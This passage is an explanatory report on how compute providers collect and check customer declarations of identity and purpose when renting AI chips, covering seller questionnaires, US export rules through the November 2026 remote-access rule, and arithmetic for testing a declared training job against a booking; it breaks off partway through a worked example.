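# Customer Declarations of Purpose and End Use for Rented AI Compute: How Reliable They Are

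## What customers declare when they rent AI compute

Companies that develop artificial intelligence often rent computers from a compute provider, a company that fills data centers with AI chips and sells access to them over a network. This is also called cloud computing or, where the customer gets bare machines and chooses its own software, infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Before renting out a large block of chips, a provider may ask for a customer declaration, a written statement of who the customer is, what it will run and on whose behalf.

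Two concerns lie behind the practice. The US government restricts who may obtain the most advanced American AI chips, but a company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one in another country. Some researchers and officials also want early notice when anyone sets out to train an unusually powerful model, and such a project may rent the machines it needs.

Training produces an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on example data. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work. Both can occupy thousands of chips, so a large order does not by itself show which one the customer plans to do. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200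 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Twenty thousand such chips working together would need about 58 days, which is why such work happens in large data centers.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures the hardware, not the job it runs. The term comes from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses. A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, and adding the scores of all the chips in a building gives its total. In export control, the end user is whoever finally uses an item or service, and the end use is what they use it for.

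### The rental chain

The simplest rental has two parties, a provider and a customer that trains a model for itself. Large deals can involve more parties. A reseller may rent a block of capacity from the provider and rent it to others. The direct customer, named on the contract, may be acting for someone else, either openly, as a contractor building a model for a client, or as a front company that conceals the party it rents for. The end user is the party that will own or use the trained model, and the provider may never have dealt with it.

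Datasection, a Tokyo-listed company once known mainly for data analytics, was running 20,180 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) in Japan, Australia and Thailand by May 2026. According to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026), essentially all of its AI infrastructure revenue, 30.5 billion yen in the year to March 2026, came through one intermediary, NauNau Japan. Datasection cites confidentiality and describes the customer behind NauNau only as one of the world's largest cloud service providers. The Financial Times and other outlets have reported that the customer is Tencent, the Chinese technology group. Datasection neither confirms nor denies this. The customer may not be the final user, since a cloud company can rent capacity to its own clients.

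A chain like this also gives the provider a motive not to question the customer closely, because losing one order can eliminate most of its expected sales. In November 2026 Datasection cut its sales forecast for the year from 162 billion yen to 17 billion after a single AI order was terminated, according to EconoTimes' *Datasection Cuts Sales Forecast 89% After ¥80 Billion AI Order Is Terminated* (2026).

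The Wall Street Journal traced another chain, which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a server builder in California, and some 2,300 of them ended up with an operator in Jakarta, which rented them to INF Tech, a Shanghai startup. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal at the time. INF Tech develops AI for finance and health, and could easily declare its end use as "finance and health applications". That may well be true, but the provider would learn very little from it about what model INF Tech was training or who else might use it.

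### What a declaration claims

In a full declaration, customers state who they are, what they will run, and for whom and for what purpose. Outsiders can test some of these claims much more thoroughly than others.

A customer's identity is the easiest declaration to check. Egan and Heim (2023) expected providers to get details of identity and ownership without much trouble, because companies already keep them ready for their banks, and to check them against government registries. Their paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, is the source of most later proposals. It also warned that shell companies could hide the real owners. The workload, meaning the computing job itself, is harder to check, though the provider's usage records offer some evidence. The claim about beneficiary and purpose is the hardest to check, because the same training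 run on the same chips could serve a maker of hospital software or an army, and nothing on the machine need show which.

A declaration is any written statement of identity, purpose or end use, whether or not anyone checks it. It becomes a certification when a named person signs it, vouches for its truth and may be liable if it is false. Verification means checking the declaration against evidence that the customer does not control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which counts only a process that yields information showing, with a high degree of confidence, whether someone has violated export controls. A signed form is not verification under either definition.

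Avellar and Grunewald also separate checks on where chips are, who has them and what they are doing, and their effectiveness ratings fall in roughly that order. They rate on-site inspection of a chip's location "high", enhanced checks on a buyer's identity "medium", and comparison of a customer's declared use with its known line of business "low". That comparison will catch a bakery that orders ten thousand GPUs, but not a front company with a plausible website and AI product. Audits of how much capacity a provider has supplied to each customer do better, at "medium", but nobody yet uses them for export control.

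### A seller's questionnaire

Edgevana, which sells high-performance computing equipment, puts a guided questionnaire to buyers before it will deal with them. Edgevana's *Export-compliance KYC* lists four things a customer needs to have ready:

- company details: the legal entity, its incorporation and its registered address
- beneficial ownership: anyone who holds 25% or more
- deployment details: the hardware requested, the data center and the end use
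- an authorized signer, "someone who can legally certify"

The customer completes the form, Edgevana reviews it, and the customer is then "cleared to buy". Edgevana says this takes about 15 minutes.

Edgevana's questionnaire covers all three claims, but it puts two of them under the same heading as the hardware order and the data center's address. Edgevana asks for a signer with the power to bind the company, which makes the questionnaire a certification rather than just a declaration and makes a particular person responsible for any false answer. The signature doesn't show how closely Edgevana reviews the answers, and answers typed in 15 minutes give a reviewer limited information.

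Sellers differ in what they ask. EMARQUE AI, which supplies AI servers in Malaysia, requires customers to identify the end user, intended application, ownership and location. Its *Enterprise AI Server Compliance Form* also requires them to disclose any changes to this information after the sale.

The European cloud provider Exoscale uses a simpler document for rented chips. Its *End User Certificate GPU* (2025) is a page of terms that the customer accepts by clicking a button. The customer certifies that its headquarters, its parent companies and any ultimate owner with half or more of the company are outside certain countries, including those under a US arms embargo (group D:5 in the EAR), such as China. It also promises not to share access without consent, not to use the chips for military purposes without the necessary licenses, and never to use them for weapons of mass destruction. Exoscale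 records the account, the name and email address of the person who clicked, the time, and the version of the terms.

Those terms require the customer only to rule things out, not to describe what it will run. A promise of "no military use" gives the provider nothing to compare with the customer's later usage pattern, whereas a month of activity could contradict a declaration of "inference for a customer-service chatbot". The ownership thresholds differ too. A company with a 30% shareholder in Beijing would report that shareholder on Edgevana's questionnaire but could honestly accept Exoscale's ownership clause.

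### Proposals to collect a stated purpose

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking, where institutions must identify their clients and those clients' owners, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Microsoft had already called for something similar in AI when Egan and Heim listed possible KYC duties for compute providers. At the time, US cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim wanted the duties to apply only above a threshold of total FLOP, set at first near the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. Only a handful of models would have crossed it.

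Above the threshold, the provider would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and check the answers against registries. It would also obtain "a high-level overview of the purpose" and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer was subletting to. It would then continue to monitor the customer. Egan and Heim give two examples of what should prompt a closer look: a customer buying more compute than its stated project should need, and usage that does not fit the stated purpose, such as signs of training when the customer had described deployment. In this design, the stated purpose is a baseline for detecting such departures, so the provider does not have to believe it.

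Egan and Heim acknowledged that a customer's planned use "can be difficult to verify in practice", partly because providers sell privacy as a feature. Some offer confidential computing, in which the hardware hides the customer's data even from the provider. A customer might also split a large project into pieces that each stay under the threshold, as bank clients once split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit.

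According to their account of banking, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for more than a decade after 1972, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers. The parallel with customer declarations is loose, because the problem was banks failing to report rather than customers lying to them. But it suggests that a duty to collect information achieves little until someone is penalized for ignoring it.

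Later writers have mostly extended this scheme. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, explicitly made the provider a verifier, whose role includes checking that a workload matches the type the customer declared. In their example, a developer says it used its compute to train several small models, not one large model that would fall under stricter rules. The provider compares that account with actual usage and flags any mismatch. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would go much further and tie access to large-scale compute everywhere to a verified identity, a declared project purpose and auditable records, as one part of a system for pausing dangerous training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also includes stated purpose among the things providers should establish, but notes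 that a customer turned away by one provider can get around this check by spreading its work over several others, or over several countries.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has objected to cloud KYC as incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy (*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*, 2026). Policy has nonetheless moved toward having providers ask. Since November 19, 2026, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the EAR, has put a license requirement on data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

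### No crate to follow

Export controls developed around goods that are shipped. The buyer signs a statement saying who will use the goods and for what, and an official can later visit the delivery address to check that they are there. If they are missing, someone has broken a promise. Rented chips stay in the data center, so an inspector could find every chip in its rack with the right serial number and still not learn who had been logged in to them.

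When compute is rented rather than exported, the provider keeps the chips. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, compared the two arrangements for BIS. They judged that once a chip has shipped, the exporting side can't control what it does or stop it. A provider can see how much compute each customer uses, because it bills for it, and can cut the customer off at any moment. Heim and colleagues likewise rate closing a customer's account as highly feasible. In their assessment, a provider can't currently check the particular code or data in a job without looking at it directly.

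The power to stop a job is most useful while the job is running. Once a customer has finished training a model and downloaded the weights, closing its account will not bring them back. Some data center operators also do not run the machines in their buildings. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) distinguishes operators that provide GPUs as a service from those that only house servers belonging to tenants, who may have sub-tenants. An operator that only houses servers can switch off the power, but it has no billing record of chip-hours to compare with a tenant's or sub-tenant's stated purpose.

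A provider of rented compute can see a good deal about how much compute a customer uses and can act on that information, but it relies on the customer to say who the real user is and what the work is for. A front company can fill in Edgevana's questionnaire as quickly as an honest startup can, and may give neater answers. If a dishonest customer loses nothing by signing, the statement may be weak evidence.

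## What US export rules require to be certified

Export officials have collected signed statements about end users for decades, and the forms compute providers now give customers borrow heavily from them. Usually, a foreign buyer signs the statement, the exporter collects it, and BIS reads it when deciding on a license or when a shipment has gone astray. Renting out compute adds another party, the tenant, whom this process was not designed to cover.

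### End-user statements for shipped goods

An end-user statement says who will ultimately use an item, where, and for what. Exporters often write their own and ask customers to sign it, even when no license is needed, to protect themselves. The exporter keeps the signed statement on file, and no official sees it unless BIS asks for it.

When an exporter applies for a license, the EAR often require a Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser. The parties can use BIS's form BIS-711 or put the same content in a letter. The ultimate consignee is the company abroad that receives the goods, and the purchaser is the company that buys them. An official of each company signs the statement, and the exporter then sends it to BIS with the application or keeps it on file.

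The consignee states on the form whether it will use the goods itself, build them into another product, resell them in the same country, re-export them, or do something else, which it has to describe. It also states its usual line of business and how long it has dealt with the exporter. The signers certify that the facts are true to the best of their knowledge and that they know of nothing inconsistent with them. They promise to tell the exporter promptly if the facts or their intentions change, and not to pass the goods on in ways the license or the EAR do not allow.

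A data center operator in Malaysia could fill in this form truthfully and tell BIS almost nothing about who will use the chips. None of the five answers mentions renting. The operator could tick the first box, "used by us", without obviously lying, because it receives the servers, installs them and keeps them for years. A scrupulous operator might instead tick "other" and explain that it rents them out.

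For many exports to China, the exporter needs a different document, an end-user statement from China's Ministry of Commerce. Government backing gives this statement more weight than a company's own signature, although the ministry is hardly neutral on American chip controls.

Britain and Germany use similar forms with a different emphasis. In the UK, the end user signs an undertaking, which the exporter submits to the Export Control Joint Unit with its license application. The end user describes the intended use and promises that the goods will not be used for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them, or passed on to anyone known or suspected to want them for that purpose. Germany's export control office, BAFA, has separate end-use certificates for different kinds of goods. These put more weight on where the goods stay, and the end user commonly promises not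 to re-export them without BAFA's approval. For some weapons, the end user also consents to later on-site inspections. Like BIS-711, all of these forms deal with whoever holds the goods.

### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule about cloud customers under emergency powers against malicious cyber activity, not under the EAR. The rule was meant to carry out two presidential orders. The first, from January 2021, required the Commerce Department to make US IaaS providers identify their foreign customers. The second, the Biden administration's AI order of October 2023, added a requirement for reports on large training runs.

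The identification half would have required each US provider to run a written customer identification program and make its foreign resellers do the same. Customers would have supplied their names, addresses, contact details, means of payment and the IP addresses they connected from, along with details of their beneficial owners. The provider would have checked those identities, and the provider rather than the customer would have certified the program to the Commerce Department every year.

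The reporting half came much closer to a declaration of workload. A provider that knew of a transaction in which a foreign person might train a large model with potential for malicious cyber use would have had 15 days to report it. Besides the customer's identity, the report would have covered:

- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- its expected start and end dates
- the type of AI chip
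- the customer's security practices, including how it protected the model's weights

The 2023 order set an interim threshold of more than 10^26 operations on a sufficiently fast cluster. A provider could get the chip type, and perhaps a rough estimate of the total operations, from its billing records. Only the customer could have supplied the planned dates and security practices, so the rule would in effect have required providers to ask for them. The list covered the size and timing of a run but not the purpose of the finished model.

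President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, while the rule was still a proposal. That removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order survived, so the Commerce Department could still finalize the identification requirements, but it appears never to have issued a final rule. Providers have no duty under the proposal to file either kind of document.

### The May 2025 guidance

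The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025, was the next attempt to put customer certifications into binding rules. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) lists its main parts: worldwide license requirements for advanced chips, three new license exceptions, revised authorizations for data centers, and controls on the weights of some models. Some of the ways to avoid needing a license required the consignee to certify limits on what it would pass on, including through cloud access. Companies mostly had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but days before that deadline BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

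The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises but does not require companies to seek a signed end-user certification from new customers before doing business with them involving advanced chips. This advice applies especially to customers outside a group of close US partners. The certification should identify all the parties to the transaction and the intended end use. The customer should also certify that it will not pass the chips on for military-intelligence uses or weapons of mass destruction.

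The guidance then describes what such a form could contain. Unlike BIS-711, it lists renting out compute as a separate purpose. A customer can say that it will consume the items itself, hold them as stock, resell them, provide IaaS (for example, to "enable AI model training"), or do something else. If it is not the end user, it names the known end user. It gives the location of its headquarters or its ultimate parent's, and the same for the end user if that is a different company. A customer that is itself an IaaS provider attests that it is not giving access to advanced chips for training models on behalf of parties headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. It also promises to comply with the EAR and to impose the same requirements on its own customers. The form ends with a certification that includes a name, title, phone number, email address, date and signature.

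No official routinely receives this form. The supplier is supposed to check it for errors and mismatches, such as a phone number from the wrong country. The Bureau of Industry and Security adds that a customer's unwillingness to attest may be a red flag, a fact that should prompt the supplier to inquire further. It also says its suggestions are not meant to replace forms that companies already use. All of this is guidance, so a supplier does not break the law by skipping the form.

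The data center signs a second document affirming that the end user is authorized to operate at its location and that the data center has the infrastructure to run the type of server being exported. These modest claims are unusually easy to test. For example, a site visit can show whether the building has enough power and cooling for the servers. BIS recommends that suppliers confirm the claims by visiting the site or using independent certified auditors, but it suggests no comparable visit to find out whose model the servers are training.

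BIS also calls for extra scrutiny of data centers that can run at least 10 megawatts of advanced AI hardware, because they could supply a large amount of compute for training on behalf of companies in countries of concern. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at most, so 10 megawatts would run nearly 8,000 H100s, not counting power for cooling. Reaching the threshold does not by itself require an operator to certify anything, and the rest of the guidance still applies to smaller sites.

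#### Training for a company headquartered in a D:5 country

On the same day BIS explained when training a model could itself bring a license requirement into play. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) describes three situations, all involving training "for or on behalf of" a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau:

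- someone exports chips to an IaaS provider, knowing that the provider will use them for such training
- a provider that already has the chips puts them to such use, which BIS treats as a transfer because the end use or end user has changed
- a US person supports the training or works on it

In each case, a license may be required only if there is also "knowledge" that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or a military-intelligence end use or user. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and BIS warns companies not to "self-blind".

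Taken literally, the statement did not restrict ordinary commercial training. A Shanghai hospital chain could rent chips in Singapore to train a diagnostic model, and without knowledge of a forbidden use, nobody would need a license on this ground. The form that BIS recommended the same day is stricter. In it, the IaaS provider attests that it is not giving access for any training on behalf of parties headquartered in D:5 countries. A provider serving the hospital chain could not honestly sign it, even though its business was lawful.

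Hardly any provider can tell whether a model will end up with an intelligence service. The broad attestation is more practical because it replaces that question with one that a company registry can help settle. But it also makes a refusal to sign ambiguous, since the refusal may come from a front company's supplier or from a careful provider with a legitimate Chinese customer.

The attestation also covers only training, so a provider that rented thousands of chips to a Chinese company for inference could sign it truthfully.

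BIS can add a foreign party to the Entity List for training models that could support the forbidden uses, even if nobody has violated the EAR. Foreign organizations on this list need a license to receive US items.

### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made certification a formal condition of more favorable license review for a narrow class of exports. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200, when they are sent from the United States to end users in China or Macau. BIS had been reviewing these applications under a presumption of denial. It now reviews them case by case if the applicant supplies a set of certifications; otherwise it still presumes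 denial.

The applicant, normally the exporter, makes nine certifications to BIS through the agency's online licensing system. Several concern the supply of chips in the United States. For example, the exporter must show that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers and will not exceed half the volume shipped to those customers. Five of the nine cover who will use the chips and how.

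**Barred users and uses (clause iv).** The applicant confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It also confirms that military end users, parties on the Entity List and parties under certain other sanctions will not get remote access to the chips. The clause treats remote access by these parties as a prohibited act in itself, which form BIS-711 does not do. An exporter in California, for example, has to certify who will be able to log in to chips at a data center in China.

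Under the customer screening clause (clause v), the applicant must submit to BIS the ultimate consignee's description of its know-your-customer procedures for keeping barred users out. The rule's preamble calls for "rigorous" procedures, but the clause requires only a description and sets no minimum content. A consignee could also describe excellent procedures but apply them badly.

**The list of remote users (clause vi).** The applicant gives BIS a list of the chips' intended IaaS users who are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The applicant gets the names from the consignee or another party that knows them. This is the most useful of the five documents because BIS can check the names against its own lists and intelligence reporting, and omitting a user is more clearly a false statement than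 describing screening vaguely. But the list covers only the users intended at the time of the application, and the rule sets no schedule for updating it, even though a cloud company may gain and lose customers every week.

**Model weights and trained systems (clause vii).** If the consignee or end user rents out the chips, the applicant "verifies" three things: that the renting company complies with clause iv, that it will not transfer weights trained on the chips without BIS authorization or to any end user not disclosed in the license, and that it will not give a barred party direct or indirect remote access to any algorithm trained on them. The promise about weights still applies after the job ends, when the provider can no longer enforce it by cutting off access. Some customers may find the promise about trained algorithms nearly impossible to keep. A company that trains a public chatbot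 on these chips would be promising that no military end user will ever open an account, under its own name or anyone else's.

**Physical security (clause viii).** The applicant describes the consignee's physical security, which helps prevent chip theft but has little bearing on remote use.

Clause vii lets the applicant verify "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", so an exporter can apparently satisfy it by asking the Chinese company and passing on the answer. The result is a secondhand declaration, and the company whose conduct is in question still holds the evidence. The clause does, however, put the answer under the signature of an American company that US authorities can easily reach.

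The Bureau of Industry and Security promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It does not say which elements are relevant. It can check some from Washington, such as shipment totals or whether a name on the remote-user list is also on the Entity List, but it would need access to usage records inside China to confirm that nobody outside the remote-user list has logged in.

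The same rule requires an independent laboratory to test a sample of the chips before export to confirm their performance. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in any party to the deal. But the rule doesn't require an independent body to check the customer screening or the list of remote users. BIS therefore gets third-party evidence that the chips are H200s, which Nvidia has little reason to lie about, but relies mainly on the parties' word about who will use them.

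The agency expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated the added paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate seems too low to include tracing the ownership of a Chinese cloud company's clients.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The January rule covers chips going to China but left open what happens when a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia or Japan. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centers could therefore rent chips to customers even when shipping them the same chips would have required a license.

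The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, narrows that gap but stops short of declaring cloud service an export. The new section, 15 CFR 744.24, attaches the license requirement to the chips. Exporting, re-exporting or transferring them within a country requires a license when there is "knowledge" that they will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. Indirect access counts, so going through a reseller does not remove the requirement. BIS reviews applications case by case.

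#### How much compute is "significant"

The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations per second, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take them about four years, so the rule reaches customers far smaller than those who train the largest models. The threshold is also much lower than the 10-megawatt line of 2025, since 760 H100s in eight-chip servers draw about one megawatt. The 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech reportedly rented in Jakarta would exceed the threshold several times over.

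Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a customer's total compute across "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites with 400 H100s each for the same Shanghai customer total about 12.6 million TPP and need a license, though either site alone would be at about half the limit. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves customers headquartered in D:5 countries from their other compute.

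Law firms describe the total slightly differently, with Morrison Foerster referring to compute provided to "companies" of this kind and Wiley Rein to compute provided to "an entity". The difference matters to a provider with fifty small Chinese customers rather than one large one, because it may have to add their compute together and would then need a reliable answer from each about where it is headquartered.

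#### Changes in use and existing services

A statement that was true when the chips shipped can become false later, and the rule covers this. Suppose a Japanese operator imports a thousand H100s for a French client, the client leaves, and a Shenzhen company takes over the whole block. Although the chips haven't moved, their use has changed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, to obtain a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies whether or not the party holding the chips took part in the original sale. An end-user statement collected at purchase wouldn't help. The operator would need to get a new declaration from each new customer and require existing customers to report a change of parent company.

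Data centers that already provided significant compute to such companies before the rule came out have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Some operators will have difficulty telling whether they need a license. One that rents to an intermediary, as Datasection does with NauNau, must first learn who is behind the intermediary.

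The legal status of past arrangements is disputed. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about earlier remote-access deployments "significant but contestable", which is unsurprising given what BIS told the industry in 2009 and 2014. The rule is an interim final rule, so it binds companies now, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and may change it in response. Morrison Foerster says industry should comment in particular on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

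#### Does the rule ask for a customer certification?

According to BIS's summary of the rule, data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. Neither the summary nor BIS's description of the new section 744.24 mentions a certificate for the customer to sign, a required form like BIS-711, or a set of assurances like those in the January rule. The supplier is responsible for knowing its customer and can choose how to investigate.

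Most providers will presumably want to start with a signed declaration of headquarters and ownership, but existing forms may not be enough. The due diligence that BIS describes covers any ownership or control, so Exoscale's ownership clause would miss minority shareholders that a provider is now supposed to identify. Such a shareholder would not normally make a company's headquarters Chinese, and the customer's order may still not need a license.

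The declaration also matters because the license requirement depends on what the supplier knows. A supplier with a plausible signed answer and no reason to doubt it is in a very different position from one that never asked.

Under the same rule, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers prone to diversion, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. License applications may well include the older end-user statement. BIS would then again receive a Malaysian operator's declaration that the chips are "used by us", but under a rule where the identity of the operator's tenants also matters.

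### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS clearer authority. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, so that BIS could control remote access to listed items as it controls their export. BIS would then not have to rely on its controls on chips to regulate the cloud services that run on them. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but that bill went no further. It passed the current bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate does not appear to have voted on the current bill, which will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

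The bill would affect customer declarations mainly indirectly, by giving BIS direct authority over remote access and leaving the details to the agency. It would not itself create a form for customers to sign. The November rule has to define a violation in terms of an export, a re-export or a transfer, and a company that rents chips may argue that it did none of these. Under the bill, BIS could write a rule that applies to the renter and require the renter's own certification as a condition of logging in.

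### When the stated purpose changes the answer

Suppose two companies, one headquartered in Lyon and the other in Shanghai, each ask a provider in Japan for 1,000 H100s that are already in its racks. Neither has a parent company elsewhere, and both declare that they will train a model to read medical scans. The Shanghai company's order comes to 15.8 million TPP and needs a license under the November rule, while the Lyon company's order does not. This would still be true if both declared that they would train a general-purpose language model instead. If the Lyon company moved its headquarters to Shanghai, it would need a license for the same order.

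Regulators have good reason to write rules this way, since a customer's plans are harder to check than its headquarters and can change after training ends. BIS does ask about weapons and military intelligence purposes, in the May 2025 policy statement and in clause iv of the January rule, but a customer with such a purpose has a strong incentive to declare a different one. Purpose can also matter in case-by-case review. The Shanghai company needs a license because of its identity, but the official reviewing the application will probably want to know what the company plans to train.

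In one exception, the customer's stated purpose decides whether a license is required. The November license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for an online shopper or posts for a social media user. BIS exempts them because, it says, they do not pose the same threat to national security. A Shanghai retailer therefore needs no license under this control to rent 1,000 H100s for its recommender, but it does need one to train a language model on them. Large internet companies do both kinds of work, often on the same kind of chip, and the two declarations differ by only a few words.

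Under the rule, a Chinese company that wants to train a large language model abroad without a license has a reason to lie about either its headquarters or its workload. It can rent through a front company headquartered elsewhere, or rent under its own name and say it is training a recommender. A registry search may help expose the front company, but only evidence about the workload could show that the job isn't a recommender.

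## What a declared purpose can reveal about a large training run

The Shanghai retailer that rents 1,000 H100s to train a recommender might claim on its form that it employs forty machine-learning engineers, that the job is to train a recommender, and that it will use the finished model only in its own shops. A provider could check on the engineers before the job started, through payroll filings or professional profiles, and could look for signs of a recommender while the job ran. It cannot check where the retailer will use the model, because that depends on what the retailer does with the file after downloading it.

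### What could show a statement false

A customer can make all of these claims in a single "end use" box, so it helps to sort them by the evidence that could contradict them.

| What the customer states | Examples | Evidence that could contradict it | When the provider could have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the company | Owners, funding, staff, line of business | Registries, accounts, published work | Before the job starts |
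| Size and type of the job | Number of chips, duration, training or inference | Billing records, power draw, network traffic | While the job runs |
| Content of the job | Training data, model design, abilities of the finished model | Code, data, saved copies of the weights | Only with the customer's permission or under legal compulsion |
| Intentions | Who will use the model and what for | Nothing in the provider's records | Never from the computation |

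Checking facts about a customer's company can stop a bad deal before any chips have run. A booking of 10,000 Nvidia H200s for 30 days comes to 7.2 million chip-hours, or $14.4 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. A company with two employees and no visible investors would have to explain where that money comes from and who will run the job. Because a customer can falsify the documents it provides, Avellar and Grunewald would have accredited auditors with local expertise compare them with official records.

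The size of a job is the claim that a provider can test best, and it takes only two short formulas.

### The arithmetic of a booking

A provider can estimate how much computation it has delivered to a customer:

compute delivered = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the average share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves. Avellar and Grunewald propose this calculation for audits of cloud providers. If a provider cannot measure utilization, they would let it assume a standard figure or infer one from power consumption.

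The second formula estimates how much computation a training run needs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each a short word or part of a word. The six comes from the two halves of a training step. The forward pass, which makes a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about four more. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the same total. Inference, in which a trained model answers questions, has no backward pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, the approximation used in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026).

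Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200's peak speed as 989.5 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, the booking of 10,000 chips for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) therefore delivers about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

The November 2026 rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is again roughly 760 chips, because an H200 scores 15,832 TPP, about the same as an H100. By the same figures, those chips deliver 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP in 30 days at 40% utilization, enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The 10,000-chip booking is about 13 times the threshold. But the threshold doesn't depend on how long the chips are used, so a customer that stayed just under it for a year could do about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as the 10,000-chip booking delivers in its month.

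These estimates are rough, and utilization is the least reliable number in them. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) compares utilization figures from training software with readings from counters in the chips. In one case the software reported 24.5% when the counters showed 15.6%, because its formula did not suit the model's design. After a correction, both methods gave about 18% for runs of a similar model on 1,536 GPUs. At 18%, the 10,000-chip booking would deliver only 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. But a customer that trains with 8-bit numbers can get up to twice as many operations per second from the same chips. Very long documents also require more operations per token than the six-operation rule predicts.

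A provider can easily be wrong by a factor of two even when the customer is honest, so the method is good for catching discrepancies much larger than that.

### Three declarations for the same 10,000 chips

Suppose a customer makes the booking and declares its purpose as "fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The declared job needs 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP by the six-operation rule, and the booked chips would finish it in 18 minutes. The full booking delivers about 2,400 times as much compute as the job needs.

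No plausible error in utilization could explain a gap that large. The customer may still have an innocent explanation, such as hundreds of trial runs followed by weeks of serving the model to users. But then the customer has left most of its plans off the form, and the provider has good reason to ask about them before granting access to the chips.

Suppose the customer declares that it will be "pretraining a 100-billion-parameter customer-service model on 15 trillion tokens". Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. This job needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP and would take about 26 days, which fits the rental period and leaves a few days for restarts.

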